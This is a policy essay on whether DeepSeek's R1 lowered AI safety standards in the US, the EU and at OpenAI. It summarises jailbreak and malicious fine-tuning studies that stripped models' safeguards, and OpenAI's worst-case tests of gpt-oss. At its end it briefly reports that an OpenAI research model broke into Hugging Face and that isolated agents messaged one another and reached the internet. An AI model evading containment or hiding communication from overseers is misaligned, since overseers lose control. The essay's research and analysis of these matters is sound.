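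The most widely reported test came from Cisco, which sells security products for AI, and the University of Pennsylvania. Their researchers used an automated method to get around the safeguards of several models on 50 harmful prompts, and R1 blocked none of them. The method worked on 26% of the prompts with OpenAI's o1 and 36% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But Futurism reported that it worked on 96% with Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, which is only two prompts fewer than with R1. R1 was about as easy to misuse as Llama, which had been available for six months, though R1 was better at reasoning.

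Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, gave each model 1,260 unsafe prompts without such an attack. They used a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 because the full model was too large for their computers. They counted 151 unsafe answers from R1 (12%) and 15 from OpenAI's o3-mini (1.2%). The comparison somewhat overstates the safety of o3-mini itself, because OpenAI's filters stopped 565 of the prompts before they reached the model. About 2% of the remaining 695 produced an unsafe answer. But users of OpenAI's service face those filters too, so the tenfold gap is a fair measure of what an ordinary user would have experienced.

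The gap largely disappears when an attacker can fine-tune the model. In *Illusory Safety* (February 2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI tested the same distilled version of R1 and three closed models that customers could fine-tune: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four refused almost every harmful request at first but complied with most of them after malicious fine-tuning, and their harmfulness scores rose from 6% or less to over 80%. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), by the same team, reports the same weakness in OpenAI's newer GPT-4.1.

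This bears on the marginal-risk argument, because someone able to fine-tune a model in early 2025 could already get unguarded help from the leading American companies' models. R1 therefore added less risk than the Cisco figures suggest. But the closed developers could fix the problem. Murphy and colleagues thought a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks they used, and a company can also withdraw fine-tuning. DeepSeek could do neither for the copies people had downloaded. It does not seem to have fixed the problem in later models either, since FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed almost completely under attack.

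Anthropic also tested whether DeepSeek's models would give information about biological weapons that is hard to find online or in textbooks. Amodei told ChinaTalk that they did worse than basically any other model the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not think models of that generation were dangerous in this way, but expected that later ones might be within a year or so.

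R1 was therefore a near-frontier model with weaker safeguards than its closed rivals, which is the first condition for a race to the bottom.

### The January orders

The main federal actions of 2025 all came on or after the day of R1's release, so their dates alone settle little.

| Date | Federal action | Rival named | Background before R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | None | Campaign pledge since late 2023 |
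| 23 January | Trump signs a replacement order | None | Same pledge |
| 11 February | Vance speaks in Paris | "Authoritarian regimes" | Campaign against AI regulation |
| May to July | Congress considers a moratorium on state AI laws | China, by supporters | House report of December 2024 discusses overriding state law |
| 23 July | White House publishes its AI Action Plan | China | Biden's officials had advised against restricting open weights |
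| 11 December | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | "Adversaries" | Same House report |

Biden's order, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government (Defense One, 2024). It did not require them to pass the tests or get permission to release their models. Revoking it clearly lowered a federal standard, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary testing agreements with the government continued.

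Trump began promising to scrap Biden's AI order soon after Biden signed it, and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, according to Fortune (2024). In the platform, Republicans objected that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump revoked it as part of a general repeal of Biden's policies. It is the 59th of 78 revoked items in the text printed by the Federal Register (2025), between one on vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The stated reasons for the repeal concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy.

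The replacement order set a goal of "global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. It also required them to find and undo any agency actions under Biden's order that stood in the way. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers to keeping American leadership but does not mention a rival catching up. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), presented the policy as Trump "fulfilling his promise". An advocacy group's director told Fortune (2025) that agencies had by then frozen their work under the old order. All this happened before the market fell on 27 January.

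### How Sacks used R1

A week after Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted that DeepSeek's R1 showed the AI race would be very competitive and that Trump had been "right to rescind the Biden EO". Sacks wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", as Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* reports.

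Biden's order was also a weak defence, because an American company could have built the same model under it without having to report it. Until officials set a different threshold, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token. The base model under R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold. The later training that turned it into R1 added little.

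American companies had not fallen behind while the order was in force, either. According to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, Sacks himself compared R1 with a model OpenAI had released about four months earlier, and estimated the American lead at three to six months. Meyer adds that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules of its own, so Sacks was also wrong that only American companies faced restrictions.

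Trump was calmer than his adviser. He called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries", but when a reporter asked whether the company was a threat to national security, he said no and described cheaper AI as "a very good development" (Internet Governance Project, 2025). Amodei told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, but he wanted tighter chip controls to give American companies enough of a lead to use some of it for safety work. People could thus cite R1 to argue for new restrictions on chips as well as for fewer rules on AI companies.

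### From Paris to the Senate

Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris three weeks after R1 came out. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and listed avoiding excessive regulation among four priorities, according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, reported the speech as a rebuke to European regulation. Vance also warned against dealing with "authoritarian regimes", which Al Jazeera's *Vance rails against AI regulation in Paris* (2025) called a veiled jab at China. He thus brought up China mainly to discourage buying its technology. He argued that regulation could kill a young industry, and that argument did not depend on R1.

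On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Abiri reports that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. There was no comprehensive federal law to replace the state rules, so the moratorium would have left much of AI without specific regulation. Because the bill also covered taxes and spending, its narrow passage is weak evidence of how many members wanted the AI clause.

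In the Senate, supporters tied the ban to federal broadband money and then tried to shorten the ban to five years. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general still opposed it, and senators worried about losing state protections for children and performing artists. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because several supporters voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Even so, fear of China did not win the ban enough support among Republicans, who could have passed it without Democratic votes.

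### The action plan and open models

The plan Trump had ordered in January, *Winning the Race*, appeared on 23 July. It called for less regulation and suggested steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. It also said the United States needed leading open models "founded on American values" because they could become global standards. To help start-ups and academics, it proposed improving their access to computing power.

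R1 is more likely than the January orders to have influenced this passage. The order that commissioned the plan does not mention open models, and DeepSeek had since shown that a free Chinese model could spread around the world within days. But the change from Biden's policy was smaller than it looks. Biden's order had asked the Commerce Department to weigh the marginal risk of open models, and in July 2024 the department advised against restricting them for the time being. The government had never banned developers from publishing weights, so the plan had no ban to repeal, but it did encourage companies to release models in a form that gives up the safeguards outside the model.

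The plan also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, to evaluate national security risks in frontier models and to examine Chinese ones. CAISI had been called the AI Safety Institute until June. In September it compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American models, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the Chinese models did worse than the American ones on performance, cost and security.

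That result fits poorly with the case for deregulation. PC Gamer reported later in 2025 that Sacks was still arguing for fewer rules on the grounds that Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind. If the gap was that small, it had been just as small in January, and American companies had kept their lead with state laws in force.

### The December order and the states

After the Senate vote, Republican leaders tried to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill and gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump bypassed Congress by signing an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money (Federal Register, 2025). The order also told officials to draft a federal law overriding state rules that conflict with Trump's policy. The draft was to spare state laws on child safety, data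 centres and how states themselves buy and use AI.

Trump wrote in the order that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. His specific complaints were domestic: that fifty sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow, that some states force "ideological bias" into models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. Sacks repeated the race argument in January 2026, telling an interviewer that "1,200 different AI laws" could make America lose its lead, according to Fortune (2026).

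An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these rules stayed in force unless a court or Congress removed them. The order could still discourage states from passing new ones, since a legislature that did so now risked a lawsuit and the loss of funding. That would be regulatory chill, though caused directly by the federal government.

Several states had gone ahead in the meantime. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict safety bill in September 2024, four months before R1, and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. All such developers must:

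- publish a report on each new frontier model when releasing it
- report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days
- protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks

California's law also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Most of the leading companies already published such frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic supported the bill. The law raised the standard by making this practice mandatory. It would not have covered R1, which was far below its training-compute threshold. California therefore accepted the imbalance that Sacks had complained about, since the law imposed duties on the leading American developers but not on the developer of a Chinese model like R1.

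New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, later in December, after Trump's order. Legislators had agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's. Texas passed a narrower law in June against building AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide. Colorado loosened its rules by postponing its law on discrimination by AI systems from February to June 2026. However, the dispute was about the cost of compliance for businesses and public bodies, and the law does not deal with the misuse of frontier models.

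### How far R1 was responsible

Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI was the clearest lowering of a federal safety standard in 2025, but R1 did not cause it. Trump had promised the revocation more than a year earlier and gave other reasons when he carried it out. The replacement order followed from the same promise.

R1's effect on the later actions is harder to judge. It probably made officials keener on American open models, and it gave people who already wanted to override state laws a vivid example of Chinese progress. The moratorium might have got less far without it. But the House had been discussing the idea before R1, its supporters referred to China in general, and the moratorium failed. For most of the administration's actions in 2025, R1 was a justification for a choice already made. States passed the strongest new safety rules of the year despite hearing the same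 argument.

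## The European Union's postponed AI rules

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, before DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Its requirements were due to start in stages over three years, but in July 2026 the Union postponed some of them by 12 to 16 months. The postponement could be part of a race to the bottom, although the rules for powerful AI models took effect on schedule and the longest delays concern products such as hiring software and medical devices.

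### What the Act requires of systems and models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products, and for the general-purpose models inside them. A system counts as high-risk if people use it for certain sensitive decisions, such as choosing whom to hire, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. Its provider must meet requirements for data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. A company that builds a hiring tool on Alibaba's Qwen has the same duties as one that builds it on an OpenAI model.

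Developers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since 2 August 2025, but open models are exempt from some of them. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must use a free and open-source licence, earn no money from the model, and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The law firm Freshfields notes that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Developers of those models, open or closed, must notify the Commission and take steps to make them safe and secure, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

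| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Exempt | Required |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment, safeguards, incident reports, cybersecurity | Does not apply | Required |

The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and in California's SB 53, so European rules could cover Chinese models that American ones miss. Training R1's base model took about a third as many operations as the European threshold, so DeepSeek probably escaped the heavier duties, although the Commission can designate smaller models. Developers have until August 2027 to make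 models released before 2 August 2025 comply. The later deadline applies to R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, but not to DeepSeek-V3.2 or the Chinese models of 2026.

The rules are weakest when someone other than a model's developer removes its safeguards. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a person who modifies a model may take on a provider's duties, particularly if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For R1, that threshold would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning R1 on a million tokens of harmful examples would take about 2 × 10¹⁷, roughly one five-millionth of the threshold. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result is therefore unlikely to take on a provider's duties.

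### How the delay came about

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter for a two-year pause. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules. The Commission replied that there would be no pause.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of these rules to the availability of technical standards, the detailed specifications that a company can follow to show that it complies. If the standards never came, the rules would still start on a final date.

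The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this mechanism with fixed dates. Observers had expected an agreement in late April 2026, but the negotiators disagreed over the list of products covered by EU safety law, according to Mondaq. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June, and the national governments followed on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to start.

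| Rules | Old start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |

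The final law is stricter than the Commission's proposal in several ways. The Commission proposed to drop the requirement that companies ensure their staff understand AI, but legislators kept a weaker version of it. They also kept a simplified form of a registration requirement that the Commission had proposed to delete. The grace period for marking AI-generated content is four months, down from the six the Commission proposed.

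The legislators added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers systems that could foreseeably be used this way and lack reasonable safeguards. If users get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the legislators gave open-source release as an example. This probably means lighter duties for developers who cannot update downloaded copies.

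### Why the Union delayed the rules

The legislators set out their reasons in 47 recitals, none of which mentions China. They wrote that technical standards and national authorities were late, and that applying the rules without them would significantly raise companies' costs. The European Commission had given the same reasons in its proposal, whose explanatory memorandum mentions neither Chinese nor American competitors. The Commission estimated that the changes could save 297 to 433 million euros in administrative costs.

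The official reasons for the delay are fairly easy to check, because the standards that companies would have to follow were unfinished. The dispute that held up the deal was about product safety, which has little to do with open-weight models. If fear of Chinese models had driven the delay, the Union would have had most reason to relax the rules for general-purpose models, which apply to Mistral and other European developers, but it left those rules in place. Delaying the high-risk rules does not give European models an advantage over Chinese ones, because the rules treat products built on either the same way.

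Late standards do not explain why the omnibus also weakened the duty on staff training, which was already in force, or gave mid-sized companies some of the concessions that small ones had. These changes fit a wider effort to cut the cost of regulation. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) links the talk of "competitiveness" around the omnibus to Mario Draghi's report on the European economy, published in September 2024, four months before R1 was released. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the omnibus's changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly bought time.

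Missing standards and the push to cut costs are enough to explain the delay, although companies or ministers may have cited DeepSeek in private. The timing also fits these causes better than a reaction to a Chinese release. Concern about falling behind other economies probably played some part, and to that extent the delay resembles regulatory chill. American pressure may have contributed too, since Vance had attacked European regulation when he spoke in Paris. On this evidence, the postponement had mainly European causes and was not a step in a race to the bottom.

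### When a model is no riskier than one already on the market

An open release can also lower European requirements without any change in the law. Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code published on 10 July 2025. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits companies that sign it to releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must consider at least the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

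Safeguards must also withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. Refusal training alone would rarely be enough for a dangerous open-weight model. Samwald and colleagues suggest, among other measures, holding the weights back at first.

The Code asks less of what it calls a "similarly safe or safer model". To use this category, a company compares its model with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

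- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, has received the report.
- The company has enough information about it, including its capabilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The company's own model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not materially raise the risk. It must also not create a materially different kind of danger or have a known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make it materially riskier. If the model qualifies, the company does not need to use independent evaluators to test it, give such evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of its report. The company must still assess the risks itself, apply safeguards and report to the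 AI Office.

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a strong open-weight model in 2026 without effective safeguards, and a European company has an equally capable closed model. The European company can use the Chinese model as its reference only if that model has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has the report. Even then, its lack of safeguards would be a reason to think its risks unacceptable. The release therefore does not excuse the European company from outside testing. Nothing in the chapter allows a company to drop a safeguard just because a rival has none.

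The exception for older models is a possible loophole. R1 was on the market early enough to need no assessment, and its weights are public. A company whose model was no more capable could try to use R1 as a reference, but it might lack information about R1's training data, and the tests that broke R1's safeguards would weaken its case. Few developers of frontier models in 2026 would gain from the comparison. Kimi K2 would be a stronger candidate, but it came out on 11 July 2025, one day too late to qualify.

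The Code's rules on theft are looser. Signatories commit to protecting unreleased weights, for example through encryption and background checks on staff. But a model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights are public. The exemption applies even if the open model has no safeguards or its developer has not signed the Code. If a company releases a closed model in January and a Chinese developer publishes a stronger open one in September, the Code no longer requires the company to protect the January model.

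In this case an open release, Chinese or not, lowers a safety standard directly. The exemption is based on marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But the chapter does not specify how to compare models with different strengths, so a company might claim the exemption for a model that is weaker overall but better at biology. Even so, the exemption is unlikely to start a race to the bottom, because it does not apply to closed models that are ahead of every open one, and one company's use of it does not exempt another company's model.

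### Whether the rules reach Chinese developers

The first 26 companies to sign the Code included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, as Kroet (2025) reported. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and Meta had refused. Companies can show compliance in other ways, so not signing does not prove that a company is breaking the law.

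Chinese model developers also did not sign a separate code on marking AI-generated content. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by August 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Lenovo was the only Chinese-owned signatory the article named.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The limit is therefore €15 million for any developer with a turnover below €500 million. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

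The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that he also said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic.

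These powers work better on closed models, since no developer can recall downloaded weights. An earlier action against DeepSeek had the same limit: Italy's data protection authority blocked the company's chatbot in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, but Italians could still download R1 and run it themselves.

European demand for Chinese models has grown in the meantime. 虎嗅网 reports that Siemens is building Qwen into its product-management software, and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs about 92% by switching to DeepSeek-V3. It also reports that many European companies became wary of relying on American suppliers after Washington's export controls briefly took an Anthropic model offline in June 2026. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry companies are taking on serious risks with cheap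 Chinese tools.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, promised in the autumn to keep enforcing the Act and to seek an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also records criticism that enforcement is slow and under-resourced. If the Commission enforces the Act mainly against American companies because Chinese developers are harder to reach, those companies will have a stronger argument for relaxing it than European industry had in 2025.

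## OpenAI's rule about less careful rivals and its own open model

In April 2025, three months before the European Code of Practice appeared, OpenAI wrote into its rules that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In August it published the weights of a language model for the first time since 2019, after comparing the model with Chinese ones. OpenAI made both decisions within seven months of R1's release, and in both it took less careful developers into account. In 2026, however, it tightened its rules and paused some of its training around the time Moonshot released Kimi K3.

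### What the clause allows

The competitor clause is part of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds that a model can cross.

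- **High:** the model makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, for example by helping a novice to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model.
- **Critical:** the model opens a new route to severe harm, for example by breaking into many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

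A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

The clause applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

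1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
2. It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI says the fourth condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The condition requires little when the rival publishes its weights, because few safeguards remain effective once a model is downloaded, and almost any safeguard on a closed model would be more protective. The second condition is stricter because it requires a test of marginal risk, but OpenAI carries out that test itself.

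Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could drop to 50% and still meet the fourth condition. Other companies with the same clause could drop too, though none could go below 20%. The clause therefore can't produce an endless downward spiral among companies that obey it, but it could let them all drop close to the level of one careless developer.

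A second part of the framework, which has attracted less attention, also depends on rivals' behaviour. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. The four conditions do not apply to this decision, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because a rival has none, and OpenAI would not have to announce it.

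It is hard to tell whether R1 prompted any of this. OpenAI's framework named no rival, only "a growing number of labs producing frontier AI models". OpenAI also judged that even its own most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. R1 was about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous autumn, so it could not have triggered the clause, which OpenAI wrote to prepare for later models.

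### Criticism of the clause and OpenAI's defence

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported immediate criticism of the clause. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused companies of racing to build uncontrollable AI while admitting the danger. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, said the clause signalled that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions.

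OpenAI defends the rule by pointing to its conditions. The company said in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would still protect more than the rival did. In the framework itself, it argued that a careless release elsewhere limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. Under the second condition, OpenAI would have to show that the rival's model is as good at the dangerous task.

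*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed review on an internet forum, is hostile to the company but approves of the clause. The reviewer argues that a promise to announce weaker safeguards is better than silence, and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. But the reviewer does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals. The reviewer also considers the framework too vague to bind the company, because OpenAI never specifies how much assurance counts as "sufficiently" minimising a risk. This vagueness is a more serious weakness than the clause, because a company that decides for itself what is sufficient has little need of an exemption.

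The clause only allowed OpenAI to lower a standard later, so Tegmark's charge was premature if he meant that it had already lowered one. Other parts of the April revision did lower standards. OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would deal with that risk through its terms of use and monitoring. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that OpenAI no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Goldman and Kahn add that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same week without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI did not blame rivals for any of these changes.

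Goldman and Kahn also contrast the new rules with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk. The change is smaller than it sounds because, according to the forum review, the old framework measured a model's risk with its safeguards in place, while the new thresholds describe what the model could do without them.

### Why OpenAI published gpt-oss

OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models and needed a different strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing the strategy was not the company's highest priority. Two months later he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model.

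Altman then postponed the open model's release twice. In June he said the researchers had achieved something unexpected and needed more time. On 11 July he said OpenAI had to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas, because nobody can take weights back after publishing them. Moonshot released Kimi K2 that day, which may have given OpenAI a commercial reason to keep improving its model, but Altman mentioned only safety.

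OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, with 120 and 20 billion parameters, on 5 August. It said they were for people and organisations that could not afford closed models or needed to run a model on their own machines. It also said that open models made in the United States would help spread AI built on democratic values, an aim the White House had set out in its action plan two weeks earlier.

R1 probably contributed to this decision. The evidence of its influence is stronger here than for the repeal of Biden's order, because OpenAI had kept its models closed for years and Altman publicly changed his position within days of R1's release. But OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons for staying closed, and it kept its strongest models closed after August. It did give up the ability to filter, monitor and withdraw gpt-oss.

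### The worst-case study

Before publishing the weights, OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a retrained version. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained the larger gpt-oss model themselves to make it more dangerous, a method they call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

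OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of several million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with web browsing, and the other in hacking. They compared both with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and R1-0528, an updated R1.

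The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. Every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3, and no model completed any of the exercises on simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would risk discovery.

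In biology the retrained model improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold. Against the Chinese models the results were closer:

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with Chinese open models |
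|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Significantly better |
| Outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About 3–5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing |

SecureBio finished its analysis before the newer Qwen3 and Kimi K2 models came out, so it did not test them.

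The comparison was uneven because Wallace and colleagues retrained their own model but not the Chinese ones. An attacker could retrain those too, so gpt-oss probably added less to the existing risk than the table shows. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary version of gpt-oss without browsing. But a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than the researchers did, because their training data were limited and their software tools were simple.

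The safeguards contributed little to the reassuring result. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biological training data, but gpt-oss still performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model without that reduction. Attacks removed the effect of the refusal training. The case for release therefore depended on the model's limited abilities and on what people could already download.

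### Whether Chinese models set the bar

Wallace and colleagues write that they emphasized the comparison with existing models more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little after publishing a model's weights. They describe the added risk from gpt-oss as small, and their findings "contributed" to the decision to release it.

Without the Chinese models, OpenAI could probably still have released gpt-oss under its framework, since the tests suggested that even the retrained version fell short of High. It therefore did not need the competitor clause, which applies only to High and Critical models. But the Chinese releases made publication easier to justify. Without them, gpt-oss would have been a much larger step beyond what was freely available, and OpenAI would have had to defend the release on the model's absolute risk alone.

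Relying on such comparisons becomes more dangerous as models approach the High threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues warn that open models could reach that level through a series of small steps, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. They expect that even small open models could reach High if progress continues, and that developers will then need new ways to prevent harmful retraining.

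The study raised the standard of testing before an open release. DeepSeek had published its first paper on R1 without any safety evaluation, whereas OpenAI spent heavily on attacking its own model and described the results, including where gpt-oss was more capable than its competitors. OpenAI was partly applying existing rules. The April framework already treated the release of weights as a reason for new tests, and recommended that those tests include fine-tuning if the weights would be public. The European Code has a similar requirement.

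One careful release becomes a norm only if other developers follow it. Simulating an attacker with a budget of several million dollars costs roughly that much, which smaller developers may be unable to afford. A year after the gpt-oss release, Z.ai let security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing it, but OpenAI's example may have had nothing to do with that. OpenAI tested gpt-oss more strictly, but its decision to release the model also depended more heavily on rivals. Another developer could give rivals the same weight in its decision without doing the stricter testing.

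### The pauses of 2026

By 2026 OpenAI's models had become capable enough for the framework's strictest rules to matter. In February it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In July a research model broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, describes how agents that were supposed to be separate left messages for one another on an internal file service, which they also used to reach the internet.

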